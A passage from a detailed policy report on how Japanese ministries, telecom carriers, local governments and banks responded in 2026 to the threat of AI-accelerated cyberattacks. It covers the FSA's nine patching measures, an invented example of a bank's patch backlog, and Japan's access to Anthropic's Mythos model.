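The ministry (総務省) was already treating the three groups differently before Mythos. Its progress report *「ICTサイバーセキュリティ政策の中期重点方針」に基づく取組状況* (2025) lists action against networks of hijacked devices for telecoms, technical standards on safety and reliability for broadcasters, and guidelines for local governments. Local governments are responsible for their own security policies, so guidelines fit their legal position, but guidelines are least useful to an office where nobody has time to carry them out.

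### The telecom study group

The ministry had started work on telecom security before Project YATA-Shield existed. On 8 May it announced a study group on how carriers and others should respond to increasingly complex attacks. The notice, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Holding of the "Study Group on Measures Against Sophisticated and Complex Cyberattacks"* (2026), mentions ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) but not AI. The group meets in private because it may discuss specific defences, and aims to finish its report by the end of 2026.

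A law professor from Gakushuin University chairs the nine members, who include security researchers, practising lawyers and an official of a consumer group. They met four times between 29 May and 17 July. NTT, KDDI and SoftBank, Japan's big telecom groups, gave evidence on 12 June. The ministry publishes short minutes that do not attribute remarks.

By July the group was discussing Mythos, and its interim summary cites Anthropic's April announcement as a new threat, alongside figures on older threats. NICT's sensors picked up about 2.5 million attack-related packets (small units of data) per internet address in 2025, or roughly one every 13 seconds. That is ten times the 2015 figure, but only about 3% more than in 2024. The growth came before Mythos, so the figures show how much hostile traffic carriers already handled and don't measure what AI added to it.

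#### Finding attackers' control servers

The summary's most concrete proposal is to find the servers that control attacks before an attack begins. Criminals often work through thousands of hijacked devices that receive commands from a control server. A carrier can look for that server in flow data, which include the addresses, port numbers and times of connections. If infected cameras in many cities keep contacting the same foreign address, it probably belongs to a control server. The carrier can then list the address and monitor or filter traffic to it.

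The ministry has been testing this method since the 2022 financial year. According to its white paper, the trials found "a certain number" of control servers, which is too vague to show how many attacks the method might prevent.

According to the minutes of the June hearing, a carrier said it analyses flow data to protect its own equipment. It would also like to use the resulting list in security services for its customers and supply it to security firms. Another speaker was more cautious. This speaker said that companies monitoring clients' networks see only part of the internet and could use carriers' data, but that it was not yet clear how detailed the data would have to be or whether the benefit would justify the cost.

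#### What the law allows carriers to look at

The main obstacle is Article 4 of the Telecommunications Business Act, which protects the secrecy of communications. A telecom employee who violates it can go to prison for up to three years, according to the news site 日本時事新聞. Even checking where a customer is connecting in order to block the connection can be a violation by the carrier.

A carrier may still act with the customer's consent, in an emergency, or when its business legitimately requires it, such as to trace an attack on its own equipment. A general clause in the contract does not usually count as consent. Constant monitoring is hard to call an emergency measure, so under a ministry study group's 2014 interpretation it has to qualify as legitimate business. That is fairly easy to argue when the carrier is protecting its own network, but harder when it is protecting a customer's computer.

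Telecom carriers have had an industry guideline on cyberattacks and the secrecy of communications since 2007, and its sixth edition dates from December 2021. They still told the study group they would welcome clarity about what they may do in different situations.

#### What the group has concluded so far

The interim summary contains no new duty for carriers. Its main points are worded as tentative questions, ending in the Japanese equivalent of "might it not be...?", as is usual in a non-binding draft. The members suggest that carriers should be able to protect users, and stop users' devices from joining attacks, without fear of breaking the law. They also note that customers remain responsible for security on their side of the connection.

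The group suggests rules on what threat information carriers may share and with whom, how recipients must handle it, and how to keep the process transparent. So it has said more about what carriers might be allowed to do than about what they must do. This was a reasonable place to start given current law, because a duty to protect customers would be unfair if a carrier risked prosecution for carrying it out.

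Funding was also a concern at the first meeting, where members wanted carriers to be able to profit from security work and train staff through it. According to the July minutes, one member doubted that schemes based on goodwill could last as they grew. The same member thought it would be difficult to act fast unless users agreed beforehand to accept some risk of mistaken filtering. A small shop might accept that risk, but a hospital waiting for test results might not.

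#### Hijacked devices at home

The group treated some cheap streaming boxes as an urgent problem. The boxes are sold with the promise of free television, but they let criminals relay traffic through the buyer's home connection, a setup known as a residential proxy. The interim summary estimates that Japan has tens of thousands of these devices.

The boxes are valuable to thieves because they are in Japanese homes. According to police figures for 2025, 99.4% of observed attack traffic came from foreign addresses, and a bank can treat an unexpected foreign login with suspicion. If a thief connects through a box in an Osaka home, the login looks like an ordinary customer's. The ministry's existing scheme for scanning internet-connected devices also has trouble detecting the boxes because they sit inside home networks.

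Carriers know who their subscribers are and can warn them, but they reported that many owners of vulnerable devices did nothing after a warning. The group therefore discussed better warnings, checks on how the devices are sold, and tests of whether filtering the devices' connections to control servers would work. None of this depends on Mythos, though a thief who uses AI to try more accounts faster would have more use for IP addresses that appear to be in Japan.

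### The KDDI breach and a second panel

日本時事新聞 reports that an intruder had access from 16 May to 17 June to an email system that KDDI provides to internet companies. The intrusion began before Hayashi's meeting and was still going on when KDDI gave evidence to the study group. The intruder exploited a software vulnerability and took addresses and passwords that could be used to read the mailboxes of about 7.62 million users.

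The ministry ordered KDDI to explain itself and issued a written warning on 29 July. The ministry found that several security failings had combined with the vulnerability, and that KDDI had stored the leaked passwords without encryption or similar protection. KDDI made the breach public 22 days after one of the internet companies first told it of a problem. The ministry requires KDDI to report its progress every quarter for at least a year.

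No published finding links the attack to AI. Much of the damage came from failures that the alert's basic controls address, and a patch alone would not have protected passwords stored that way.

Carriers already had to report leaks of communications to the ministry without delay, and in 2025 the ministry found that Rakuten Mobile had broken this rule by waiting more than three months. The ministry responded to KDDI with guidance rather than a formal order. It has never issued a formal order over unauthorised access, 日本時事新聞 reported, citing the ministry's own papers.

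In October the ministry set up a second panel, on data protection and security in telecoms in "the frontier AI era". Its remit explicitly includes regulation. 日本時事新聞's *通信のサイバー防御、総務省が論点整理案 楽天モバイル・LINEヤフーは制度化を要望* (2026) describes a draft of 19 November, which again takes the form of questions. The draft proposes using rules to ensure that large carriers take security measures, and giving support to small and medium-sized ones. The panel plans interim conclusions in January 2027 and a final report around the summer.

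The draft separates risks that AI has made more frequent from risks that frontier AI has changed in kind. It calls for thorough basic measures against the first. For the second, it says carriers should act in advance by using AI to find flaws and by assuming that an intruder may already be inside. One member warned that technical standards could soon go out of date, so a carrier could meet them all and still not be safe. This is a good reason for duties to require regular testing as well as specific equipment.

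Some companies asked for rules. Rakuten Mobile proposed mandatory AI checks for vulnerabilities before manufacturers release key products, or a certification scheme for products used in critical infrastructure. That would put part of the burden on the suppliers who write the patches, for whom the May alert set no standard. LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo Japan, wanted a legal framework for companies to decide to stop a service to contain an attack. The ministry is wary of this in its draft. Stopping a service may limit the damage, but it also cuts off people who depend on it, so the panel would first have to settle when a company could stop a service, how much of it could be stopped, and what the company would have to tell the public.

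On 24 November KDDI asked the same panel for an interpretation of communications secrecy that would let it analyse traffic with AI at all times and send data to outside monitoring services, according to 日本時事新聞's *KDDI、通信のAI常時分析を認める整理を要望 「通信の秘密」巡り総務省検討会で* (2026). Carriers had raised the same legal uncertainty in June. KDDI's request is technically sound, because software needs a baseline of normal traffic to detect unusual traffic. It would also let a company that had just exposed millions of mailboxes examine its customers' connections more closely and pass some data to others. The panel could reasonably allow this only with strict limits on what carriers keep and who receives it.

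#### Blocking websites

On 20 November, a working group under the second panel began to examine an even more intrusive measure, blocking access to websites. The government had called for the review in its emergency package that month. Attackers had been threatening to publish stolen personal data, and the ministry wanted to know when carriers could block sites that displayed such data or spread malicious software.

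When a customer opens a website, their computer normally asks the internet provider to translate the site's name into a numerical address. The provider can check each name against a list of blocked sites and redirect matching requests to a warning page. This requires checking every customer's requests, including those of people who never try to visit a blocked site. The ministry therefore considers that blocking breaches the secrecy of communications and needs a legal justification.

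Its officials suggested that the criminal law's defence of necessity might sometimes provide one, as it has for child abuse images since 2008. In that scheme, a private body relies on doctors and lawyers to decide which sites qualify, and carriers block those sites voluntarily. For online casinos, however, another ministry panel had concluded in July 2026 that carriers should not block sites based on a legal interpretation alone and that a law was needed. That panel's chairman, the Kyoto law professor Sogabe, was also one of the five people proposed for the new group.

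Both positions can be right if the new group limits itself to real emergencies. A site showing millions of people's details does more harm the longer it stays up, and parliament cannot pass a law in time. Necessity is a much weaker basis for a permanent list, because there is time to legislate for one. Officials left open the possibility of a law once there were enough cases to learn from. The group planned to report early in 2027.

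### City halls

Officially, the May alert reached city halls through the same chain as any other warning. Hayashi's meeting added a second route, through the three associations of local leaders. Either way, the alert went to whoever manages the municipality's computers, who in a small town may also have other duties.

In its white paper, the ministry describes local governments and regional companies as short of staff and of opportunities to get security information. Many find it hard to protect themselves alone, and some may not realise that they need to. The ministry encourages them to help one another through eleven regional groups. Across the country, these groups held 21 seminars and similar events and 14 incident exercises in the 2025 financial year.

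#### Hayashi's letter of 4 August

Hayashi repeated his request in a letter to governors and mayors on 4 August, after a series of attacks that included one on the food company Nichirei. He asked them to lead the work themselves and find the money and staff with help from the central government, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Local Govts Asked to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). The timing was better than in May, when councils had just begun to spend their budgets for the financial year that started in April. In August they still had time to plan for the next one.

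The ministry offered local governments more help than it had in May. MLex's *Japan asks local governments to strengthen AI cyberdefenses* (2026) lists a nationwide scheme to assess their vulnerabilities, more training and support, and possibly a dedicated service they could consult about AI-related threats. The ministry also asked them to manage risks from their suppliers more closely.

A national scheme makes sense because many towns buy the same products. If testers find a flaw in one town's tax program, they can warn every other town that uses it, and the supplier can write one patch for all of them. But an assessment only identifies problems. Someone still has to decide which ones matter, pay the contractor to fix them, and check that the repaired system can still issue certificates.

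#### Can a small town do what the government asks?

The white paper's cybersecurity chapter has no figures for the number of municipal security staff or their budgets, but a rough calculation still gives some idea of the difficulty.

The government recommends constant monitoring as a basic measure. There are 168 hours in a week, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least four full-time people, not counting cover for illness and holidays. A town with one person for all its computers therefore has to buy monitoring from a company or share it with neighbouring towns.

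Training is also scarce. Even if municipalities had taken every CYDER place in 2025, each would have had only two or three places. The intermediate classroom course for local governments, which teaches administrators to handle an incident on their own initiative, ran ten times in eight regions.

In November the cabinet released roughly ¥10 billion for municipalities and other uses. Even if municipalities had received all of it, they would have had an average of less than ¥6 million each, perhaps enough to employ one official for a year.

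A small town can carry out some of the measures in the alert itself, such as listing its equipment, requiring more than a password to log in, keeping a separate copy of its data and deciding whom to call if something goes wrong at night. These steps cost relatively little and would help against attacks like those in Britain in the autumn. Most small offices would need outside help to watch the network day and night, or to judge which of forty new flaws an attacker will use first. Hayashi's repeated appeals to mayors' leadership could change how a town spends its money but not increase the supply of specialists.

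#### The offer in November

On 6 November the ministry asked local governments to have AI models check their systems for vulnerabilities, and it promised a support team, working with highly specialised companies, to help every one of them. Hisayuki Fujii, by then the minister, announced this at a press conference on 10 November. The team is also meant to help municipalities' contractors carry out the checks, which is sensible because the contractors often run the systems.

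Towns cannot remove the risk of depending on contractors by themselves. In October, a breach at the cloud provider IDCF affected 495 companies and municipalities. A town among them could have patched all its own computers and still been harmed. Towns can demand better security in their next contracts, but small customers have little bargaining power with large suppliers. The ministry could negotiate standard terms for all municipalities, which might help them more than another letter would.

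How well the support team works will depend on its size, which Fujii did not give. More than 1,700 municipalities may ask for help at once, particularly if AI checks produce long lists of flaws. If the team can help only a few dozen a month, the last will wait years.

### The transport ministry's meeting of 28 May

The transport ministry oversees six of the 15 sectors: aviation, airports, railways, water, logistics and ports. On 28 May it gave them its own, plainer version of the government's requests. Some local governments also own waterworks, so they received the same message from two ministries.

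In its slides, the transport ministry presents security spending as a way to avoid losses and keep services running. It asks operators to assume that anyone can be attacked, and to plan how they would limit the effects and carry on. Such planning suits transport, because a railway that loses its ticketing computers may still be able to run trains if staff have practised doing so, though it has to stop them if it loses its signalling.

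The ministry's warning that a closed network is not necessarily safe also applies to old software. Closed networks do not receive patches automatically, and engineers who trust the isolation have less reason to install them. An intruder who gets in may find flaws that other operators fixed years ago.

Closing a network still helps, because it keeps out the many attackers who search the internet for exposed machines. But a closed network also needs monitoring and backups.

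Operators were also to review their defences as they moved more of their business onto computers. The ministry wanted to exchange information with them, particularly about campaigns by foreign states. Its slides do not list a support desk for technical help, so a small ferry port that found a suspicious login would know to report it but not who could help investigate.

### The notice to hospitals

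The health ministry (MHLW) did less to adapt the message. Its slides reproduce the NCO's two summary slides and contain nothing specific to medicine. A hospital often cannot patch a scanner without its manufacturer, and cannot always switch it off while patients are waiting. The slides offer "risk mitigation" as the alternative to a patch but give no example of what that would mean for a scanner.

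## 22 May 2026: the nine measures asked of banks and insurers

Banks and insurers got far more detailed advice than hospitals. Four days after the government-wide alert, they received a letter asking them to take nine measures. The letter covered, among other things, what their maintenance contracts should say, when they might test a patch less thoroughly, and how to prepare for switching off a service.

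### Who asked, and how firmly

The request came jointly from the FSA and the Bank of Japan, although Katayama announced it that morning as an FSA request. The Japanese original is signed by the heads of the FSA's three bureaus, another senior FSA official, and Kazushige Kamiyama, an executive director of the Bank of Japan. The FSA's English translation omits the signatures. MLex's *Japan's financial sector urged to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) named the agency and "a Bank of Japan official" as the senders. In the letter, only the FSA promises further work of its own.

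The five officials addressed the letter to "relevant business operators". According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama said it was for the institutions the agency supervises. The nine measures are in an attachment, which the working group of 14 May had compiled.

In the letter, the officials used the ordinary word for a request (要請), set no penalty and did not ask anyone to report back. Global Finance's *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* overstated it by calling it an "unprecedented joint emergency directive".

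The only time limit is in a footnote, under which institutions should proceed with "approximately one month as a general guideline", taking account of what AI developers were doing. That pointed to late June, shortly before Anthropic was due to report on the first 90 days of Project Glasswing, though the FSA did not mention Anthropic's deadline. The footnote does not make clear whether institutions should finish the work by then or only have it well under way. On 4 June the FSA gave credit cooperatives nearly the same sentence, with "promptly" instead of the one-month guideline.

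A month is very short for some of the measures below. The FSA called the nine measures a stopgap and expected institutions to move later towards automating how they handle vulnerabilities.

### Measures 1 to 3: deciding what matters most

The Financial Services Agency (FSA) wanted each institution's top executive to treat frontier AI as a problem for the whole company. The business, risk, IT and finance departments were to work together, and the executives in charge of IT and information security were to help set the policy and follow its progress. The agency had reason to start with top executives, since its July report on computer resilience described boards that called cybersecurity a top concern but did not regularly review their defences, or reviewed them as a formality without seriously discussing money and staff.

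Next, an institution should choose which services and systems to protect first. The FSA considered it unrealistic to expand IT departments much in a short time, so existing staff had to concentrate on fewer things. Systems that outsiders can reach and that support essential business, such as internet banking, should come first. Where several banks share a system, they and its operator should agree beforehand on who does what.

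The third measure was to clear the "technical debt" of those priority systems, meaning the neglected upkeep that makes them harder to defend and change. Institutions were to check which software each system contained and how its network was connected, so that they would know at once which machines to patch when someone announced a flaw. They were also to close unused network ports, delete unneeded administrator accounts, install overdue patches and replace products that their makers no longer supported.

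In its inspections and other monitoring since October 2024, the FSA found that some institutions' lists of equipment and software were incomplete or lacked the details needed to manage security flaws. Some institutions assessed risks only in the parts of their network that were directly connected to the internet. Others knew of serious flaws in important internal systems but did not fix them because they relied on their outer defences. The FSA did not say how many institutions had each problem, so its findings don't show how common the problems were.

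### Measures 4 and 5: people and contracts

The FSA asked institutions to find more people for patching, although it had called a large expansion of IT staff unrealistic. It said they should reconsider the schedules of other projects on their priority systems and borrow staff from other IT teams. They also need people to judge which flaws matter, because many flaws announced at once can overwhelm that work before anyone installs a patch.

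Regional banks have few staff to reassign. According to the July report, they had hired an average of 5.4 mid-career IT specialists each over the previous three years. In a smaller survey of regional banks, 94% said it was hard to find or train highly specialised staff, and 89% said their systems staff were ageing.

Vendors do most of the patching, so the fifth measure concerns their contracts. A bank should check that its maintenance contract covers patching, sets out each side's role and allows urgent work at night and on holidays. It should also ask whether the vendor could still meet the agreed service levels if many institutions needed patches at once. For shared and cloud systems, the contract should require the operator to report which patches it has installed.

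The FSA also told banks to plan for a vendor that cannot keep up. According to the Japanese text, banks should then be ready to narrow further the set of flaws they patch, which the English translation softens to "prioritization". They should also have a procedure for formally accepting the risk of delay.

### Measure 6: ranking flaws when there are too many

Most organisations rank vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0.0 to 10.0. The base score measures the flaw's technical severity, using factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much control it gives. Other parts of the system adjust the score for whether exploit code exists and for the organisation's own circumstances.

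The FSA assumed that many institutions chose what to patch mainly by CVSS score and by whether exploit code had appeared, an approach it said no longer works well. Attackers already use flaws without high scores, and the agency expected frontier AI to make this more common. Exploit code may also appear immediately after a flaw or its patch becomes public, so a flaw may remain without an exploit for only a few hours.

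The FSA did not explain why modest scores mislead, but one likely reason is that CVSS rates flaws one at a time. An attacker can use one flaw to get a foothold and another to gain an administrator's rights, and the pair may be much more dangerous than either score suggests. 柏村 (Kashiwamura, 2026), in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか*, notes that Spain's central bank, relying on Anthropic's account, singled out this ability to combine flaws when it described Mythos. (Kashiwamura is a researcher at an institute of the insurer Dai-ichi Life.)

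A published base score also cannot reflect where a particular bank uses the software. A flaw scoring 9.8 on a print server that outsiders can't reach may be less urgent than one scoring 6.5 on the internet-banking login page. CVSS lets banks adjust the score for this themselves, so the FSA's objection applies mainly to banks that rely only on the published score. The FSA asked banks to judge how a flaw could affect their own services and how likely an attack on it was to succeed, then fix the riskiest flaws first.

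#### Testing less to patch sooner

A bank normally tries a patch on a copy of its system before installing it, which can take days or weeks. The FSA suggested that banks consider a "reasonable" reduction in testing, weighing the risk of a breakdown from too little testing against the risk of an attack before the patch is installed. It also told top executives to expect that less testing might cause more frequent outages.

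This is an unusual suggestion from a bank supervisor, and the agency's own statistics explain its caution. Japanese financial institutions reported about 1,600 system failures in the year to March 2026. Of those they had classified, software faults made up 39.2%, management and human error 29.3%, and outside intrusions and denial-of-service attacks 8.2%. In one case, a change to the format of foreign-payment messages went live after inadequate tests, and payments piled up.

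Mistakes outnumbered attacks by more than eight to one. But these figures count incidents without measuring the damage, and one theft of customer data may do more harm than twenty short outages, so they do not show that testing matters more than speed. They also cover a year that ended before Anthropic announced Mythos. Still, a bank that shortens every test would add to the most common kind of incident.

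### Measure 7: when a patch cannot go in quickly

When a patch would break another program or the bank cannot install it soon enough, the FSA recommends a virtual patch. The bank leaves the vulnerable software unchanged and places a filter in front of the system, often a cloud-based web application firewall, with a rule that blocks attempts to exploit the flaw.

Such a filter can be ready quickly, but it protects only the network path it sits on. A new variant of the attack may get past it, and an intruder already inside the network may never pass through it. The FSA therefore also asked for defences within the network: dividing it into sections, requiring more than a password from administrators, and installing software that detects suspicious behaviour on individual machines. The bank should then assess the remaining risk and have someone formally accept it.

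### Measure 8: stopping a service on purpose

The FSA wanted top executives to consider in advance whether they might themselves have to shut down a priority system, one the bank chose under measure 2 because its customers depend on it most. It wanted institutions to settle the criteria and procedure before an emergency, check that their continuity plans would work, and know how they would deal with customers. It also wanted them to prepare in the same way for losing a supplier's software or service because of a serious flaw.

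A shutdown can keep a thief out of people's accounts, but while it lasts they may be unable to pay rent or wages. Much of the harm from the bank's decision falls on its customers, many of whom would never have been victims of the attack. If customers did not understand the reason for a deliberate suspension, it could also set off the withdrawals that Katayama feared from an attack.

Banks have reason to plan for suspending services because they may have to do so anyway, and an orderly suspension is better than a forced one. On 18 June Masahiko Kato, president of Mizuho Bank and chairman of the Japanese Bankers Association, began preparing the public by saying that banks could suspend services such as ATMs "in order to protect customers' assets" (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026).

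The FSA set no threshold for shutting down a system and left each institution to write its own. That makes sense for a branch system or an app, but less so for payments, where one bank's decision to shut down leaves others waiting for money. The request includes no procedure for banks to coordinate a shutdown.

### Measure 9: sharing what they learn

No institution could follow all the news about frontier AI alone, so the FSA asked each to collect information from Financials ISAC Japan, its industry associations and the authorities, and to share its own methods in return. Small banks gain most from this because they can learn from larger ones, for example when a megabank has already found that a patch breaks a common payment program.

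### An invented example: 200 patches and capacity for 60

In a hypothetical example, a regional bank receives 200 patches in a month, but its staff and vendor together can normally test and install only 60.

The president takes charge and chooses twelve priority systems, with internet banking at the top. The bank's updated software list shows that 35 of the patches are for functions it does not use or for old servers it can switch off. That leaves 165, of which 70 affect the priority systems and another 20 affect less important machines from which an intruder could reach those systems. The bank treats these 90 as urgent, whatever their CVSS scores, and lets the other 75 wait.

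Postponing a project for branch tablets frees enough people for 12 more patches, and shortening tests allows another 8. The bank also asks its vendor for extra engineers, but other clients have asked too and the vendor has none to offer. The bank can now handle 80 patches, which is 10 short of the urgent total.

| What happens to the patches | Number |
|---|---|
| Not needed | 35 |
| Installed this month | 80 |
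| Flaw blocked for now with a virtual patch | 10 |
| Postponed, with the risk formally accepted | 75 |
| Total | 200 |

The bank makes a rough calculation to decide where to shorten tests. A full test takes ten days and a short test takes two, but the short test raises the chance of an outage by three percentage points. For internet banking, the bank puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.2% a day and the damage at ¥2 billion, so waiting eight more days adds an expected loss of 8 × 0.2% × ¥2 billion, or ¥32 million. An outage would cost ¥50 million, so the short test adds an expected loss of 3% × ¥50 million, or ¥1.5 million. The bank therefore chooses the short test for internet banking.

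The bank comes to the opposite conclusion for the core ledger and chooses the full ten days of testing. Outsiders cannot reach the ledger directly, so the bank puts the daily chance of a successful attack at 0.002%, with damage of ¥5 billion. Waiting eight days therefore costs an expected ¥0.8 million. The short test would add an expected ¥30 million, because an outage would stop the whole bank and cost ¥1 billion.

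Nobody can know that the daily risk is 0.2%, but the short test for internet banking is the better choice as long as the risk is above roughly 0.01% a day. A rough judgement is often enough to choose between two tests. The calculation leaves out customers' losses unless the bank includes them.

The president also decides when to stop internet banking. If criminals begin using one of the ten unpatched flaws against other banks and the vendor cannot confirm that the filter blocks the attacks, the bank will suspend online transfers, keep its ATMs and branches open, and review the decision every six hours.

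If another 200 patches arrive the next month in the same proportions, the bank will have 90 new urgent patches and 10 left over, but capacity for only 80. That leaves it 20 short, and the shortfall grows by 10 every month, not counting the postponed patches. The nine measures can get a bank through a short surge, but a longer one requires faster ways of working, which is presumably why the FSA called the measures a stopgap.

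### When many banks need the same engineers

The invented vendor's refusal suggests where the request is weakest. According to the July report, more than 90% of regional banks use shared computer centres. Vendors run 46% of these centres and lead banks run 31%. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 13 centres.

Banks that share a system need only one test and one installation between them. Patching is harder when one company maintains separate systems for several banks. Each system then needs its own test and installation, often in the same week, because the banks all learn of the flaw on the same day.

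The FSA asked every bank to confirm that its vendor had enough people. Suppose a vendor with 100 engineers truthfully tells each of ten banks that it could send them 20. Every bank can then confirm that its vendor has enough people, although the vendor would need 200 engineers to help all ten at once. No single bank can detect the shortfall, because it does not see the other contracts. The vendor can detect it, and so could the FSA if it collected the banks' answers, but it did not ask for them. The working group would have been a natural place to compare the numbers, because several of the big vendors belong to it.

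Banks did not always check their suppliers well, either. The FSA found that some sent out yes-or-no questionnaires without asking for evidence, did not visit important suppliers, or left security specialists out of decisions about renewing contracts. It acknowledged that suppliers sometimes refuse to give banks the information they need. A small bank has little power to insist, and changing its core-system vendor would take far longer than a month.

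### What banks did next

The fullest account of the work inside a bank is *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣､AIが暴く脆弱性と大量パッチ* (北山 [Kitayama], 2026), a late-September article in the business publication Toyo Keizai. One large bank, which the article does not name, increased its cybersecurity staff from about 300 to about 500 over the summer. Only around 50 of the newcomers were the bank's own employees, and the rest came from vendors and consulting firms. Staff still complained that they were short of people. The bank installed more patches that summer than in an average full year.

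The US government's vulnerability database also shows the surge. It had listed 57,908 flaws by the end of August, already more than in all of 2025, with a sharp rise from May. Many of these flaws are in products that no Japanese bank uses, so the total overstates the work for any one bank. Still, the FSA's forecast of a surge in patches was right, at least for this bank.

This example covers only one bank, and a large bank can pay for 150 outside staff. They came from the same vendors and consultants that smaller banks rely on. If the other big banks hired in the same way, a regional bank may have found it harder to get engineers in August than in May, even if it followed the request exactly.

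The bank's experience also supports a criticism Kashiwamura made in June. He agreed with the nine measures but thought human effort alone could not keep up, and wanted banks to use AI to detect flaws, analyse logs and rank patches, with people checking the results. The FSA did not include the use of AI in the nine measures, although the government had recommended it in an alert four days earlier. The omission is understandable because few Japanese banks could have obtained the strongest models in May, but it was harder to defend by September, when 500 people were still not enough.

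It is unknown how many institutions carried out the nine measures. The FSA's July report repeats them but gives no compliance figures, though the suggested month had passed. The agency does collect such figures on other subjects. In September 2025 it asked banks to do more against the criminal use of accounts, and it surveyed them within a few months. Banks had made progress since an earlier survey in warning customers and analysing cases, but much less on measures that required changes to their computer systems. The nine measures consist largely of such changes.

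The FSA returned to the request on 9 October, after intruders had broken into several online services and stolen customer data, including images of driving licences. It referred institutions back to the May measures and asked them to check their defences, their suppliers' security and their incident plans, and to fix any gaps promptly. It also told them to look harder for signs of forgery when customers submit photos of identity documents, since a thief with a stolen licence image could try to open an account. From April 2027 the rules will generally require banks to read the chip in the document instead, and the FSA urged them to switch as early as possible. It again asked institutions to check themselves and did not ask them to report the results.

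## June 2026 onward: Japan obtains access to Mythos

On 12 May, the FSA told Reuters that Japanese banks were increasingly interested in Mythos but did not say whether any had formally asked for it, Okasaka reported. When the agency wrote to the banks on 22 May, none of them could yet use the strongest models. By 3 June, the government and some banks had access to Mythos, and some banks could also use a rival model from OpenAI.

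### OpenAI's offer of 29 May

Katayama met Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Tokyo on 29 May. He told her that OpenAI would let certain Japanese financial institutions use GPT-5.5-Cyber under a memorandum. According to the Financial Services Agency, she understood that the institutions already had access and that work would now begin. She would not name them, but said they were existing OpenAI customers and major institutions "of the kind you would imagine".

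According to Kihara of Reuters, the Nikkei newspaper had reported a day earlier that the three megabanks were expected to get the model. MUFG and Mizuho declined to comment. Kihara also reported that OpenAI's decision followed talks between the Japanese and US governments, and that European companies had received similar access first.

Bessent had told Katayama that the US government counted three models as frontier AI: Mythos, GPT-5.5 and a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini. Katayama did not present the offer as second best, but she thought Mythos probably had some extra functions, so it would be worth having both.

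### Mythos arrives on 2 June

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, which had started with about 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members were based in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Power, water, healthcare and communications were better represented than before, and many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on.

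Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a Japanese megabank might affect nearly that many, but one on a regional bank or a town's waterworks would not.

Katayama had agreed to coordinate the timing of her remarks with the announcement, and she spoke to reporters in Tokyo at 10.45 that night. She said the new members included the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions. Matsumoto confirmed the government's access on 3 June and said it would become part of Project YATA-Shield, according to a Japanese report quoted in PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. "The fact that the door has opened is a major step forward," he said, as quoted in Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Anthropic had first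 announced the model eight weeks earlier.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic did not name the new members, and Katayama declined to name the banks because their contracts were private. The banks were very probably Japan's three megabanks. According to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*, Nikkei expected in May that those three would get Mythos. Global Finance later reported that Katayama had named the same three in June as eligible for advanced AI tools, including Google's. It is not publicly known whether any other Japanese institution was included.

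It is also unclear who in the government can use the model. The NCO was to work with companies and IT firms on repairs, but Asia News Network reported that the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance had access. Katayama said Japan had mentioned other critical sectors in its talks with the United States. Taira met visiting Anthropic executives on 3 June and urged the government to consider extending coverage across critical infrastructure.

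The price is not public either. Katayama said that the government had paid nothing and was staying out of the banks' contracts, according to the Financial Services Agency. A day later, according to a report quoted by PulseAugur, Matsumoto refused to say how much money was involved in the dealings with Anthropic, saying it was not a matter for the public. The two answers are compatible if Katayama meant only the banks' access.

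### Who searches which software

According to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*, Glasswing's terms let members use Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their own systems and draft repairs, but restrict disclosure of the output. Mizuho could therefore search the code of its own banking app but not a competitor's.

Vendors wrote much of that code. Katayama said that only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, and that outside specialists would do the practical work at other companies. When reporters asked whether the vendors had their own access, she did not answer directly.

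The ministers' remarks suggest a procedure, though neither minister set one out. The bank and its vendor load a copy of a program into a test environment, where Mythos searches it and reports possible flaws. Specialists discard the false or trivial ones. The vendor then writes a patch, perhaps with the model's help, and the bank tests and installs it. If the flaw is in another company's product, the bank has to report it to that company and wait for a fix.

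Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its Firefox browser after a search with Mythos, according to The Next Web. Mozilla writes and releases Firefox itself, but a Japanese bank has to go through its vendor, so it will probably take longer to repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. Access to Mythos may therefore add to a bank's backlog of unpatched flaws before it improves the bank's security.

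The searches are likely to be most useful on programs that exist only in Japan. Microsoft can search Windows for flaws on behalf of all its users, but few outsiders will examine a ledger program that one vendor wrote for one bank. Katayama noted that Japanese companies still run a relatively large share of their systems on their own premises, and hoped that banks would find distinctive ways of protecting them.

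She also hoped that vendors and the financial working group would pass on what the first banks learned, but the limits on disclosure may hinder this. A bank can probably tell the group how many people it needed to check the results, or which kinds of old code caused the most trouble. It may not be allowed to describe a particular flaw, even to another bank with a similar system. A vendor they share could still fix the flaw in both systems.

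### What stops sensitive code from leaking

When the model searches code for flaws, both the copy of the code it reads and the list of flaws it finds need to be kept secret. The list is the more dangerous of the two until the flaws are fixed.

Anthropic requires each organisation to meet its security requirements before getting access. FStech, citing Nikkei, reported that the megabanks would have to pass security vetting and sign agreements before connecting the model to live systems. These checks guard against a careless or compromised bank, but do less to protect the bank if the leak happens at Anthropic.

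The government had warned operators about this risk in its May alert. The contract terms that cover it are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the code leaves Japan or how long Anthropic keeps it. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5, its general-use model, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. If the same rule applied to Mythos, Anthropic could keep a copy of a bank's code for 30 days after each search.

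### No published Japanese results

As of early December 2026, no results of the Japanese work appear to be public. Matsumoto said at the start that he would not discuss progress, and on 16 June Katayama said Japan was still setting up a test environment.

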